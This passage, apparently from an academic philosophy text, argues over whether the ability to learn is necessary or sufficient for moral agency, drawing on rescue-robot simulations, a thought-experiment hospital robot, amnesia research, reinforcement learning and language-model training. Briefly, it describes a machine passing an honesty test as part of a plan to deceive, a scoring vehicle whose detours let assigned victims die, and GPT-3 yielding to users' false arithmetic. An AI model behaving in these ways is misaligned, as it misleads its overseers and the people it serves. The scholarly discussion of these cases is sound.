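The utilitarian vehicle makes a detour if that raises its score. It gains 100 points for each victim delivered and 50 for each one on board, and loses 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and exposure to hazards. Picking up someone four squares away therefore gains 50 points and loses about four. The vehicle calculates the score only up to the pickup, so it leaves out the assigned victim's death if the detour leads to it later. The dutiful vehicle also checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It brought back 1.54 victims per run on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic vehicle, which lacks this check.

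Each vehicle had the same rules on its thousandth map as on its first, but it could still respond to maps that nobody had drawn in advance. The dutiful vehicle left its assigned route only when it had the resources to spare. This creates a dilemma for the argument from new situations. If rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw, step 4 is false, because the vehicles handled unforeseen maps without revising their rules. If general rules can cover unforeseen situations, step 1 is much less obvious.

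The vehicles are not plausible moral agents. They represent a hazard zone only as a marked square, and they have no representation of why a death matters. As Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge, the repair rules refer explicitly to victims, movement and hazards, so other kinds of work would need new rules. If a trapped man begged a vehicle to rescue his daughter first, it could not take his plea into account.

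Learning would not necessarily solve this problem. A vehicle that adjusted its scores after every run would still lack the concepts to represent the man's plea. Learning could still be useful, though, because a vehicle that learned might have discovered for itself that people were dying because of its detours. Here, the designers had to foresee those deaths and add a check.

### A learner switched off at noon

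The rescue vehicles were never moral agents, so they cannot show whether a moral agent would stop being one if it lost the ability to learn. Imagine instead a hospital robot that understands why pain matters, can weigh one patient's claim against another's and can explain its decisions. It has learned much of this on the wards. Assume that it is a moral agent.

Suppose a robot has one dose of painkiller and two patients who want it. One is shouting, and the other is quiet but in worse pain. The robot gives the dose to the quiet patient because she is in worse pain. An engineer then switches off the robot's learning. A minute later, on another ward, the robot faces the same choice between two similar patients and again gives the dose to the quiet one for the same reason.

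In the notation used for MENACE, the engineer has disabled *g*, which adjusts the parameters *p*, but has not changed *p* or *f*, which produces the robot's decisions. The robot therefore keeps everything it learned before noon. Even at 11:59, *g* could have adjusted *p* in response to that decision only after the robot had made it.

Floridi and Sanders's definitions have the implausible implication that the robot stopped being an agent, and therefore a moral agent, when it stopped being adaptable at noon. Suppose the robot had withheld the dose from the quiet patient out of spite on both occasions. It would be strange to say that a moral agent had mistreated the first patient but that the second had merely suffered a malfunction.

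Someone who holds that moral agents must be able to learn could reply that moral agency is a status, which need not show in single decisions. A surgeon whose licence expires at noon is unlicensed at 12:01, even though she is just as skilled. But we know why surgeons need licences and why licences expire. The defender of this view would have to explain why an agent should stop being a moral agent when it stops learning, and neither the argument about whose rules a machine follows nor the argument about the effects of blame gave a good enough reason.

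Another reply is that the robot can still learn, in the sense that a sleeping pianist can still play. That is plausible if the engineer is going to switch learning back on at one o'clock. But suppose she needs a key to do so, and at 12:30 she drops the only key down a drain. If a reversible pause preserves moral agency and a permanent one ends it, the robot stops being a moral agent when the key falls, although nothing in the robot has changed.

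The defender might say that only the robot's own parts matter, not the key, so the robot can still learn in the relevant sense as long as its learning mechanism is intact. But if the engineer had destroyed the mechanism at noon instead of switching it off, the robot would still have made the same decision for the same reasons at 12:01.

Finally, suppose a factory builds a second robot with the same state and parameters as the first but no learning mechanism. The second robot has never learned anything, but it would also give the dose to the quiet patient because she was in worse pain. If the first robot remains a moral agent after losing its learning mechanism for good, the second seems to be one too, unless a history of learning matters in itself. That question had already come up for agents created without a history, and intuitions about them were too weak to settle it.

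The loss of learning might not be noticeable in two minutes, but it would become obvious over a year. A patient might convince the robot on Monday that it takes people who speak poor English less seriously, and on Tuesday it would make the same mistake again. The staff would trust it less and might give up arguing with it. But some people never change their minds either, and we usually still consider them moral agents, though stubborn or even bad ones.

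### Angels and the holy will

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas described agents that permanently lose the ability to change their minds. In his *Summa Theologiae*, angels receive their knowledge of nature from God when he creates them, rather than working it out from what they perceive, as people do. Each angel then makes a final choice for or against God. Aquinas held that a human will can turn either way both before and after a choice, but an angel's can do so only before. In his view, people can change their minds because they reach conclusions step by step and can reason their way to the opposite one, whereas an angel grasps the matter completely and at once.

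Aquinas held that a fallen angel never revises its ultimate aim, but he still regarded its later deliberate acts as wicked. He wrote that even when a demon tells the truth, it may do so to deceive. He evidently thought that a being could do evil even if it was unable to reform.

Aquinas's angels are an imperfect example of agents with fixed rules, because he thought God could reveal new things to them. These revelations give an angel new facts but do not change its choice for or against God. Aquinas also held that the blessed angels no longer earn merit, because they have already reached their final end. Someone who defines moral agents by their ability to earn merit could therefore exclude the blessed angels, but the reason would be that they have reached that end, not that they cannot learn.

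Kant's "holy will" cannot adopt any principle that conflicts with the moral law. God's will is his main example. Such a will has no bad principles to correct, so it has no need to learn better ones. Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that "ought" does not apply to a holy will, because it necessarily wills what is right.

A being with a holy will has no duties because it cannot be tempted, so someone who thinks that moral agents must have duties might conclude that it is not a moral agent. But if the hospital robot were tempted to give the painkiller to whoever shouted loudest, it could have a duty not to, whether or not it could learn. Kant thought that human beings can only make endless progress towards holiness, so we do need to improve, but this is because we start out imperfect.

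Aquinas and Kant evidently saw no contradiction in a good or evil will that never revises its principles, which is some evidence that the ordinary idea of a moral agent does not include learning. The evidence is limited because their examples are angels and God, who are so unlike anything else that we might hesitate to apply the ordinary idea to them.

### People with severe amnesia

With *g* switched off, the hospital robot might still learn by writing a note about Monday's complaint and reading it on Tuesday. To prevent this, the engineer would also have to stop it from carrying notes from one task to the next, a restriction whose nearest human equivalent is severe amnesia.

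Kent Cochrane, known to researchers as K.C., had a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age 30. He lost his memory of every event in his life and could hardly form new memories of events. He still knew many facts from before the accident, had average intelligence, and did as well as other people on tests of understanding others' thoughts and feelings. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reviews nearly three decades of research on him.

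K.C. could still learn some things. He still showed *priming*, in which meeting something once changes how a person responds to it later, and in some studies the effect lasted up to a year. He learned some computer skills with a method that gradually removed hints. He also learned a few new facts, such as vocabulary and the names of famous people, but usually only after many repetitions, and he often could not use them in new situations. But after five years working in a library, he could not recall its floor plan. He also did badly on a gambling task in which players have to learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid.

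Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, tested K.C. and other people who had lost their memory for events on moral dilemmas. According to Gao and colleagues, K.C. strongly favoured utilitarian answers, which accept harm to one person to save more. He explained each time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. None of the other patients had such an extreme preference, and one leaned against utilitarian answers.

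McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave 50 scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and to 11 healthy men. In one, a driver must decide whether to leave an injured hiker by the road to save the car's leather seats. The patients rejected every such selfish and terrible act, and the healthy men rejected nearly all. The groups differed over hard cases, such as whether a submarine captain should shoot a dying sailor so the rest of the crew has enough oxygen. The patients approved of 34% of these acts and the healthy men 65%.

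The interviews afterwards are more relevant to learning. The healthy men had typically developed a theory during the task, for example that it was acceptable to sacrifice someone who was already fatally wounded. The patients reported no such strategy and said they had judged each case by what felt right. If these reports are accurate, the healthy men were forming general heuristics, as an adaptable agent would, and the patients made moral judgements without forming any. But the patients may have formed strategies and then forgotten them.

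McCormick and colleagues suggested that their results might differ from Craver and colleagues' partly because they had asked "what would you do", while the other study asked what was morally acceptable. *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) compared personal and abstract wordings of the question and found that the wording did not affect the answers of either patients or healthy people. All but one of the patients were less willing than the healthy participants to accept harm for a greater good. The exception had damage that extended into the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

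The patients with amnesia could follow the cases and support their answers with reasons or feelings. That matters more here than whether amnesia makes people more or less utilitarian, since thoughtful people give both kinds of answer. The patients can also respond to new moral information. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such studies, reports that patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinion of someone's character dramatically after learning of a wrong, even more than healthy people did.

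The review also quotes the psychologist Suzanne Corkin's view that H.M., probably the most famous amnesic patient, had "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong".

None of these people is a strict counterexample to the necessity version, because they could all still learn something. The five men in McCormick's study had much milder memory problems than K.C. All of them also developed their moral abilities before their injuries, so the studies are not evidence about someone who never learned. But the kinds of learning K.C. kept, such as priming and computer skills, are not the kinds by which people usually learn from their moral mistakes. If he had hurt someone's feelings at breakfast, he would probably have forgotten it by lunch, but it would be very odd to conclude that he was hardly a moral agent when he did it.

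### Responsiveness to reasons

The hospital robot can still act on reasons after noon, and K.C. seems to have kept this ability after his accident. On a rival account, moral agency requires this ability rather than the adaptability that the learning criterion requires.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. When she acts from it, she must recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

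To test whether an agent responds to reasons, we imagine that the reasons were different and ask what the same mechanism would have led the agent to do. If the mechanism changed too, we would be testing a different one. Responsiveness therefore depends on what one rule *T* would produce from different inputs, whereas learning replaces *T* with *T*′. At 12:01 the robot would have given the dose to the shouting patient if he had been the one in worse pain, and it would not have needed to learn anything to do so.

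The other half of the theory does involve learning. Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism becomes a person's own when she sees herself as the source of what she does and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. She must also have formed this view from appropriate evidence, which children normally get from their upbringing. The theory therefore requires a certain kind of past, but not an ability to keep learning. If the robot met this condition before noon, it still meets it afterwards, whereas the factory-built copy probably never does.

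Semler's account does not include this historical condition. She argues that a moral agent needs four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Responsiveness has three parts. If a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he must notice that it would, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to change his route because of it.

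Semler then says that responsiveness to moral reasons "involves adaptability", which sounds like Floridi and Sanders's condition, but she explains it as weighing competing reasons and letting them guide one's actions. In one of her examples, a woman dividing money between two people would divide it differently if one of them had stolen from the other. The woman could take the theft into account as a new input without changing her rules.

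The abilities involved in moral understanding do not require a lasting change in the agent, though they may seem more likely to require learning because people usually learn from using them. Semler adopts a list of these abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone could do both in a single conversation and then forget it.

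The claim that a moral agent must be able to learn thus runs together three different things:

- **Having the capacity to learn.** The robot has it at 11:59 and loses it if the engineer destroys the mechanism.
- **Using that capacity.** This cannot be necessary for each moral action, because people often keep a promise or tell a lie without learning anything from it.
- **Having once learned.** This is true of the robot and K.C. but not of the factory-built copy.

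Floridi and Sanders require only that the agent be able to learn, and the case of the switched-off robot is the most direct objection to that requirement. Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives some support to requiring that the agent has learned something in the past. That would be a different criterion, since an agent could meet it and have fixed rules from then on.

Responsiveness to reasons may still require learning in one way, because some reasons are reasons to change one's own rules. When the patient points out on Monday that the robot takes people with poor English less seriously, the robot can see that she is right and treat her better. But it also has a reason to stop making this mistake with everyone, and it cannot act on that reason without learning, so someone will have to point out the mistake again on Tuesday.

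This makes the robot less responsive to reasons than a similar robot that can learn, but it can still respond to some. People also have bad habits that they recognize but cannot change, and theories like Fischer and Ravizza's do not require anyone to respond to every reason. The robot's inability to learn might excuse it for repeating Monday's mistake, but not for ignoring the patient on Tuesday after she had explained the problem again and it had understood her.

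## Learners that are not moral agents

If an agent with fixed rules can be a moral agent, the ability to learn is not necessary for moral agency. It might still be enough, as in the sufficiency version of the learning criterion. A counterexample to this version would be something that learns, acts on its own and can do good or harm, but is clearly not a moral agent.

### Four learners

*Aplysia*, a large sea slug, pulls in its gill when something touches it. If the touches continue harmlessly, it responds less and less, which biologists call habituation. Habituation satisfies Floridi and Sanders's definition of adaptability, but not the stricter definition, which requires the change to depend on the results of the slug's earlier actions. *Aplysia* also satisfies the stricter definition when it learns to leave alone food that it has repeatedly failed to swallow. A slug can also do harm, for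 example by eating a seaweed farmer's crop, but calling it a moral agent tells us nothing more than calling it the cause of the farmer's losses.

The immune system is a harder case. When a virus infects someone, the immune cells whose antibodies bind it best multiply, and some survive for years as memory cells, so the body responds faster next time. How well each cell's antibodies bind is the signal that changes the mix of cells. An immune system can save a life, but it can also attack the body, as in type 1 diabetes, when it destroys the cells that make insulin.

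The immune system is close to Floridi's hospital case. It detects something about the patient, keeps a record of it, acts without instructions and revises its responses according to what worked. It also changes the patient's temperature by causing a fever. It then cures the patient, as W did, or kills her, as H did. But calling it a moral agent would add nothing to a doctor's explanation of her illness.

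Suppose that two shops each use a trading algorithm to set the price of milk every morning. If both charge a low price, each shop earns £100 a day, and if both charge a high price, each earns £150. If only one charges the low price, it earns £180 and its rival earns £40. Each algorithm adjusts its pricing to increase its own shop's profit, and after many weeks both have learned that a price cut one day leads the rival to cut its price the next. Undercutting would earn £180 on the first day and £100 a day afterwards, or £580 over five days, whereas keeping the price high earns £750. The price therefore stays high, although nobody programmed the algorithms to cooperate.

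Saying that these programs learned from their profits to keep prices high is more informative than calling them moral agents. Both descriptions locate the source of the harm in the programs rather than in a decision by the shopkeepers, but a regulator can also use the first to work out what to change.

A toy company might rewrite its safety procedures after a child chokes. It learns from arguments as well as from sales and lawsuits. If a parent points out that the company's tests ignore younger siblings, the staff can see that she is right before another child chokes. The board might even give up one of the company's aims, for example by withdrawing a profitable toy because it is dangerous.

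| Learner | What changes | Signal | What "moral agent" adds to "cause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea slug | Its responses to touch and food | Harmless repetition, failure to swallow | Nothing |
| Immune system | The mix of immune cells | How well antibodies bind | Nothing |
| Pricing program | The price it sets in response to its rival's | Profit | Nothing beyond the fact that it learned |
| Company | Its procedures, and sometimes its aims | Money, lawsuits and arguments | That we can ask for its reasons and expect it to answer for them |

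Calling the company a moral agent does add something, but that is because people run it and so it can consider reasons. If it revised its procedures only by a formula that tracked profits, it would be much more like the pricing program, however much it learned.

### Floridi's reply

Floridi could accept all four as moral agents. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* already includes animals and organisations. An agent in his sense is a source of good or evil that responds to its surroundings, acts on its own and changes, so an earthquake can be a cause but not an agent. His best argument for being so inclusive is that if we insist on finding a responsible human behind every such source, we may blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. Recognising the source itself as a moral agent lets us evaluate and correct it directly. Floridi also puts the burden of proof on his critics, writing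 that once an agent's actions can cause good or evil, "it is unclear what more is required".

However, the practical benefits don't depend on the word "moral". When an immune system attacks the body, doctors suppress it without judging it morally, and they can find the source of the disease without looking for someone to blame.

Floridi also treats an absurd result as evidence against a theory. He says it would be absurd to consider the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, and points out that his account avoids this. It seems almost as absurd to hold an immune system morally accountable for diabetes. He could reply that an immune system, unlike a magnetic strip, acts and learns, but the example is supposed to test whether acting and learning are enough.

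Still, Floridi can simply accept the odd results, so a critic should also try to say what more is required.

### Revising means and revising ends

The pricing program changes its prices but never its aim of making a profit, just as MENACE never revises its aim of winning. Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that machines in general can work out the means to a goal that people have set for them but cannot choose the goal.

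Reinforcement learning, a common way of training machines, explicitly separates what the learner changes from the standard for judging those changes. At each step the learner takes an action, and a *reward function* assigns a number to the result. The learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to favour those with the highest estimates. The policy may change completely over many trials, but the reward function usually stays the same because it determines whether a change in the policy is an improvement.

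Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), argues that an agent that works this way cannot be morally responsible for what it does. Suppose its reward function gives 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. The argument continues:

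1. An agent whose reward function favours bad actions cannot knowingly and competently do good instead.
2. It cannot learn to have a better reward function, because its learning always serves the one it has.
3. Therefore it is not responsible for its bad actions.

Sripada considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Making some of the agent's choices random would only make it less predictable. Engineers could add a higher-level learner that chooses among reward functions, but that learner would need its own fixed reward function.

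A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. It might start by deceiving people for its own benefit, realise that it could not rationally want everyone to do the same, and stop. But engineers could also give an agent the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. This second agent could follow the same reasoning about deceit, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

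Sripada also rejects a comparison with Bayesian learning, in which someone updates probabilities in response to evidence. A Bayesian can start with almost any probabilities and converge on the right ones with enough evidence, so agents with bad aims might eventually converge on good ones too. Sripada replies that the probabilities correspond to the agent's policy, which does change, while the reward function corresponds to the Bayesian's standard of accuracy, which evidence does not change.

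The argument works best for extreme reward functions. If an agent gets 10 points for a piece of cheese and 8 for a bunch of grapes, it will knowingly choose two bunches of grapes over one piece of cheese. Likewise, an agent that values both money and its patients' welfare will sometimes do good knowingly, depending on how much of each is at stake. Sripada could reply that the agent did not choose how much weight to give each, but nobody chooses all of their basic values. The reply also seems to bring back an argument Sripada hopes to do without, Galen Strawson's argument that people are responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires behind them.

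The conclusion could also apply to people, since Sripada thinks it plausible, though unproven, that humans are reinforcement learners. People do come to find new things rewarding. Someone may become a Detroit Lions fan by watching American football with his father and friends, but on Sripada's account he had the underlying tendency to form such attachments from the start.

This argument does not count against Floridi's view, because he does not think moral agents have to be responsible. But it does show that an agent can learn a great deal about how to achieve its aims without ever questioning them.

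But the ability to revise one's ends does not seem necessary for moral agency. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aquinas thought the fallen angels were wicked even though they could never change their ultimate aim. The ability to revise one's ends is not sufficient either. If a power surge altered the pricing program's reward function so that it rewarded prices ending in seven, the program would have a new end but would be no closer to moral agency.

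The reason the ends change matters more. *Free agents*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, describes a machine that would learn from its environment how to reason under uncertainty, then apply the same principles to its own values and so become morally uncertain. A commenter objected that the design had no way of representing that uncertainty. But if the design worked, the machine's values would change because of its reasoning.

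### Learning that an act brings a penalty

Suppose the authorities fine each shop £100 for every day it charges the high price for milk. The high price then earns £50 a day after the fine, so the programs learn to charge the low price, which earns £100. If the fines stop and the programs are still learning, they will probably return to the high price. A shopkeeper who had come to think that high prices were unfair to her customers would still have a reason to charge the low one.

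Good behaviour that continues after a penalty ends is not always evidence of moral learning. If an engineer switched off the pricing programs' learning before the fines stopped, prices would stay low because the programs could no longer adjust.

Dogs show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of learning. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, notes that a dog trained not to take food from the table tends to take it once the punishment stops or the temptation increases. In research that Fleig-Goldstein cites, dogs gave a guilty look when they expected a scolding, even if they had done nothing wrong. Many owners think this look shows that the dog knows it has done wrong.

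The other acts a learner avoids are also a clue to whether it understands why an act is wrong. A program that had learned only that high prices bring fines might keep the price the same and put less milk in each bottle, but one that understood what was wrong with overcharging would see that this was just as bad.

### Machines that learn to classify actions

In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean (2017) propose an artificial moral agent that learns moral patterns from data about human behaviour instead of following rules. One of their examples uses Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which doesn't have room for everyone who needs saving. The input describes the situation, including the intentions of the person deciding whom to save. For instance, it can record that he took a bribe or wanted the passengers' belongings.

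In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), Howard and Muntean describe a neural network that learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral. They use supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its weights to bring its answers closer to those its trainers supply. They combine this with evolutionary computation, which generates many networks and keeps the better ones. The trained network should then respond to new situations in a way consistent with its training.

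The proposal suits moral particularism, the view that no set of exceptionless principles settles every moral question. Howard and Muntean discuss an experiment by Marcello Guarini, who trained networks on cases in which one person killed another in various circumstances and then tested them on new cases. The networks classified cases without exceptionless principles, but Guarini argued that reclassifying cases still required principles about what counts for or against an action.

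A network like this could learn which actions people call wrong without learning that they *are* wrong. If its training data came from a society that accepted slavery, it might learn to classify slavery as neutral, and a better moral judgement than its teachers' would count as an error in training. A robot using the network might also take bribes even though the network classified bribery as wrong, unless engineers connected the network's classifications to the robot's choices. Howard and Muntean make clear that the intentions in their model belong to the people it describes and are only data to the machine. They also allow that the machine might justify its decisions by rationalising them afterwards.

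Howard and Muntean, who compare moral virtues to practical skills that people develop through experience, could reply that children also begin by copying other people's judgements. But a child who grows up among slaveholders may later see how slaves suffer and conclude that her parents were wrong. A machine that learned morally would need to be able to do something similar, but supervised learning gives a machine no reason to disagree with its teachers.

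### Language models trained with moral rewards

Other researchers have put the moral standard into the reward function. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

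A selfish player always does better by defecting, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the reward is the two players' combined score, cooperating is always better, with 6 points instead of 4 if the other player cooperates and 4 instead of 2 if the other defects. This reward is utilitarian because it depends on consequences, whereas a deontological reward depends on the action itself and might, for example, penalise defecting against someone who has just cooperated.

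Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some moral strategies carried over to other simple games. The agents' behaviour improved by a new standard that the researchers had chosen. The agents had not discovered that selfishness was wrong, since the same method would presumably have made them selfish again if the researchers had restored the old reward.

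A 2026 study, *Pedagogical Games*, provides better evidence that moral training can have wide effects. The researchers trained a language model only on numerical games that contained no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments with quite different content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund, and when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games did not have this effect.

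The 35% reduction is the largest, not the average, but it is still surprising because nothing in the training games looked like the harmful actions in the tests. The model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden moves. It may have learned to give up some of its own gain for a group, which often prevents harm but is not the same as understanding why harm is bad.

The milk shops illustrate the difference because their profits are structured like a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both programs keep prices high, the shops earn £300 a day between them, compared with £220 if one cuts its price and £200 if both do. Rewarding the programs for the shops' combined profit would therefore teach them to overcharge customers. An agent that understood what is good about cooperation would also consider the people outside the game.

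In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that predefined moral rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users. They suggest combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences. The combined reward might take the customers' interests into account, if the people whose preferences it used cared about them. But the standard would still come from outside the agent, which would have no way to question it.

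### What critics would add to learning

#### Consciousness

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that all the standard conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness, so a machine can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious. This would explain why the pricing program is not a moral agent, since it is presumably not conscious.

However, a conscious learner is not necessarily a moral agent. A dog very probably feels pain and learns from it, so Himma needs his other conditions, such as understanding right and wrong, to exclude the dog. Semler denies that those conditions presuppose consciousness. Himma also relies on definitions of moral agency in standard reference works. These are good evidence of how philosophers use the term, but Floridi is proposing to change that usage.

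#### Intentions

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), says that computers plausibly meet four of the five usual conditions for action: something happens outwardly, an internal state causes it, it has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. They fail the other condition, which requires the internal state to consist of mental states, including an intention to act. For example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun, but only John forms the intention to stop her and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom.

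She also imagines a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns the most efficient ways to break in. She thinks its ability to learn makes no difference, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". People did not choose their basic ways of learning either, so her argument depends mostly on freedom. But she describes this freedom as somewhat mysterious and says we cannot know whether anything in a computer resembles it. This supports uncertainty about machines rather than her conclusion that they can never be moral agents.

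Michael Bratman describes intentions without this mystery. For him, an intention is roughly a plan that an agent settles on and then fills in as it goes. Some machines might have intentions in that sense. The worm program might too, but intending to break into a computer would not make it aware that doing so was wrong.

#### Commitments

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own. Someone who has promised to visit a friend understands the promise as hers and can admit that she broke it, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because their words have meaning only for the people who use them. Keshet also thinks that drawing words at random from a learned distribution is not making a choice.

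Learning is not enough for moral agency, partly because a system can learn to act differently without disowning what it did before. A woman who learns that lying is wrong may disown the lies she has told, but a pricing program that learns to charge less does not disown last year's prices.

Keshet's conclusion about language models is less secure, because it relies heavily on how they work, and a complete description of a nurse's neurons would not mention commitments either. Keshet also says that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could check this by showing the model both answers and asking it to decide between them. If it decided well, and kept to its decision when that was difficult, Keshet would need some reason other than its statistical workings to deny that it was committed.

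#### Meta-reflection

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitments, which checks whether a system has "meta-reflection". A system has meta-reflection with respect to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its resources allow when those resources change, switching strategies if necessary. Despite its name, the term does not refer to thinking about one's own norms. Suppose Ana eats meat only when starving, while Ben also eats it when refusing would offend his host. Ana has the stronger commitment to avoiding meat, because Ben's is defeated by every condition that defeats hers, and by others too.

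This is a demanding kind of adaptability, but it comes in degrees. The language model GPT-3 often agreed when users insisted that 3 + 3 = 7. The later GPT-4 did not, and Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a limited commitment to rational norms. Even a stream that gets around obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. To be responsible, a system must be committed to the relevant norms strongly enough that it fails only because of limitations people would excuse or forgive.

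The pricing program might well have a strong commitment to profit in this sense, but it would need a commitment to a moral norm. Here the test has a weakness. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a machine that recycles only to win people's trust is still committed to recycling, even if it does so as part of a larger plan to deceive them. A machine could therefore pass a test of honesty for a dishonest purpose. The best answer is that people can deceive us this way too, and we find out by seeing what they do as they stand to lose more by being honest.

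A more serious problem is that the account cannot treat anyone as both competent and incorrigibly bad. It would count the incorrigible fraudster as incompetent, whereas Vargas could hold the fraudster responsible.

#### The meaning of "moral"

Sison and Redín object that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability do not make clear what "moral" means. Floridi's definition of a moral agent gives the word a meaning, but only in terms of what the agent can bring about. On Sison and Redín's Aristotelian account, moral agents perform voluntary acts, which come from their own desires and their knowledge of what they are doing. We have to consider the agent's intention as well as the act and its circumstances to evaluate such an act. A politician who gives to the poor for publicity is not being generous, and a machine might learn to give exactly the right amounts without being generous.

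But voluntary action cannot be all that is missing, because Aristotle thought children and animals act voluntarily. He thought they lacked decision, meaning choice based on deliberation. Sison and Redín deny that machines can decide, because their goals come from outside and they only follow algorithms. But a child's first aims also come largely from outside, and Aristotle thought people need a good upbringing to learn which acts are good before they can understand why. Sison and Redín would have to show that no machine could go on to understand why, and pointing out that machines follow algorithms is not enough.

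## Which present AI systems revise their own heuristics

Most AI systems that people now use run on language models, and developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. In that respect, these systems resemble the hospital robot after noon, when its rules are fixed. But a language model can still pick up a new task during a conversation and save notes for later, and its developer can train it again. Some of these changes are much closer than others to what Floridi meant by revising a heuristic.

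### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chatbot writes its whole answer this way.

Training sets the network's weights. Suppose the training text contains "The nurse checked the patient's chart", and the network gives "chart" a probability of 20% after the first five words. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability a little, then does the same for an enormous amount of other text.

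Developers next train the model to behave as they want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

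In the notation used for MENACE, a language model's weights are *p*, the training procedure is *g*, and the calculation that gives the next word is *f*. When the developer releases the model, *g* stops, and the model may then have millions of conversations without its weights changing.

Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. Updating them is expensive, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at others. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the most serious drawback is the loss of certification. By the time a model is in use, people have measured its performance, searched it for dangerous behaviour and built other software around it. All of that work applies to one exact set of weights, so changing them puts it in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

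### Four levels

In the stricter sense, a system is adaptable only if its changes last and reflect the results of its earlier actions. Whether a language model meets this standard depends on how much of its surroundings we count as part of the system.

| Level | Does experience change its rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Only temporarily | The model can follow a new rule, but loses it when the text is gone |
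| An agent with saved memory | Yes, within limits | Saved lessons affect later tasks, although the weights stay fixed |
| A product its developer retrains | Yes, if the system includes the developer | Users' reactions can change the weights, but people decide whether and how |
| A line of successive models | The line changes, but no model in it has to | Each new model replaces the last |

### Learning within one conversation

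If someone types "cat: tac, dog: god, bird:", a good language model will continue with "drib". If they type "cat: cats, dog: dogs, bird:" instead, the same model will continue with "birds". Its weights are the same in both cases. Researchers call this in-context learning but disagree about what the model is doing.

#### The case that the model revises its rule

The model appears to have worked out a rule from the examples and applied it to a new word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of neural networks, compares the examples to temporary training data and the network's calculation to a learning procedure for that one task.

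This comparison has mathematical support. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists several proposals in which the network runs a learning algorithm internally. One proposed algorithm is gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a rule to reduce its errors.

A small example shows how a network could do this with fixed weights. Suppose the text gives two examples of a hidden rule, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4, and then asks about an input of 3. An ordinary learning program might assume that the answer is *w* times the input and start with *w* = 0. One step of gradient descent multiplies each example's input by its answer, adds the results, and scales the total by a step size. If the step size is 0.2, the new value is

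*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the program predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

Attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier text, can reach the same answer without ever storing *w*. In a simplified version, it multiplies each example's answer by how closely that example's input matches the new one, measured here by the product of the two inputs:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

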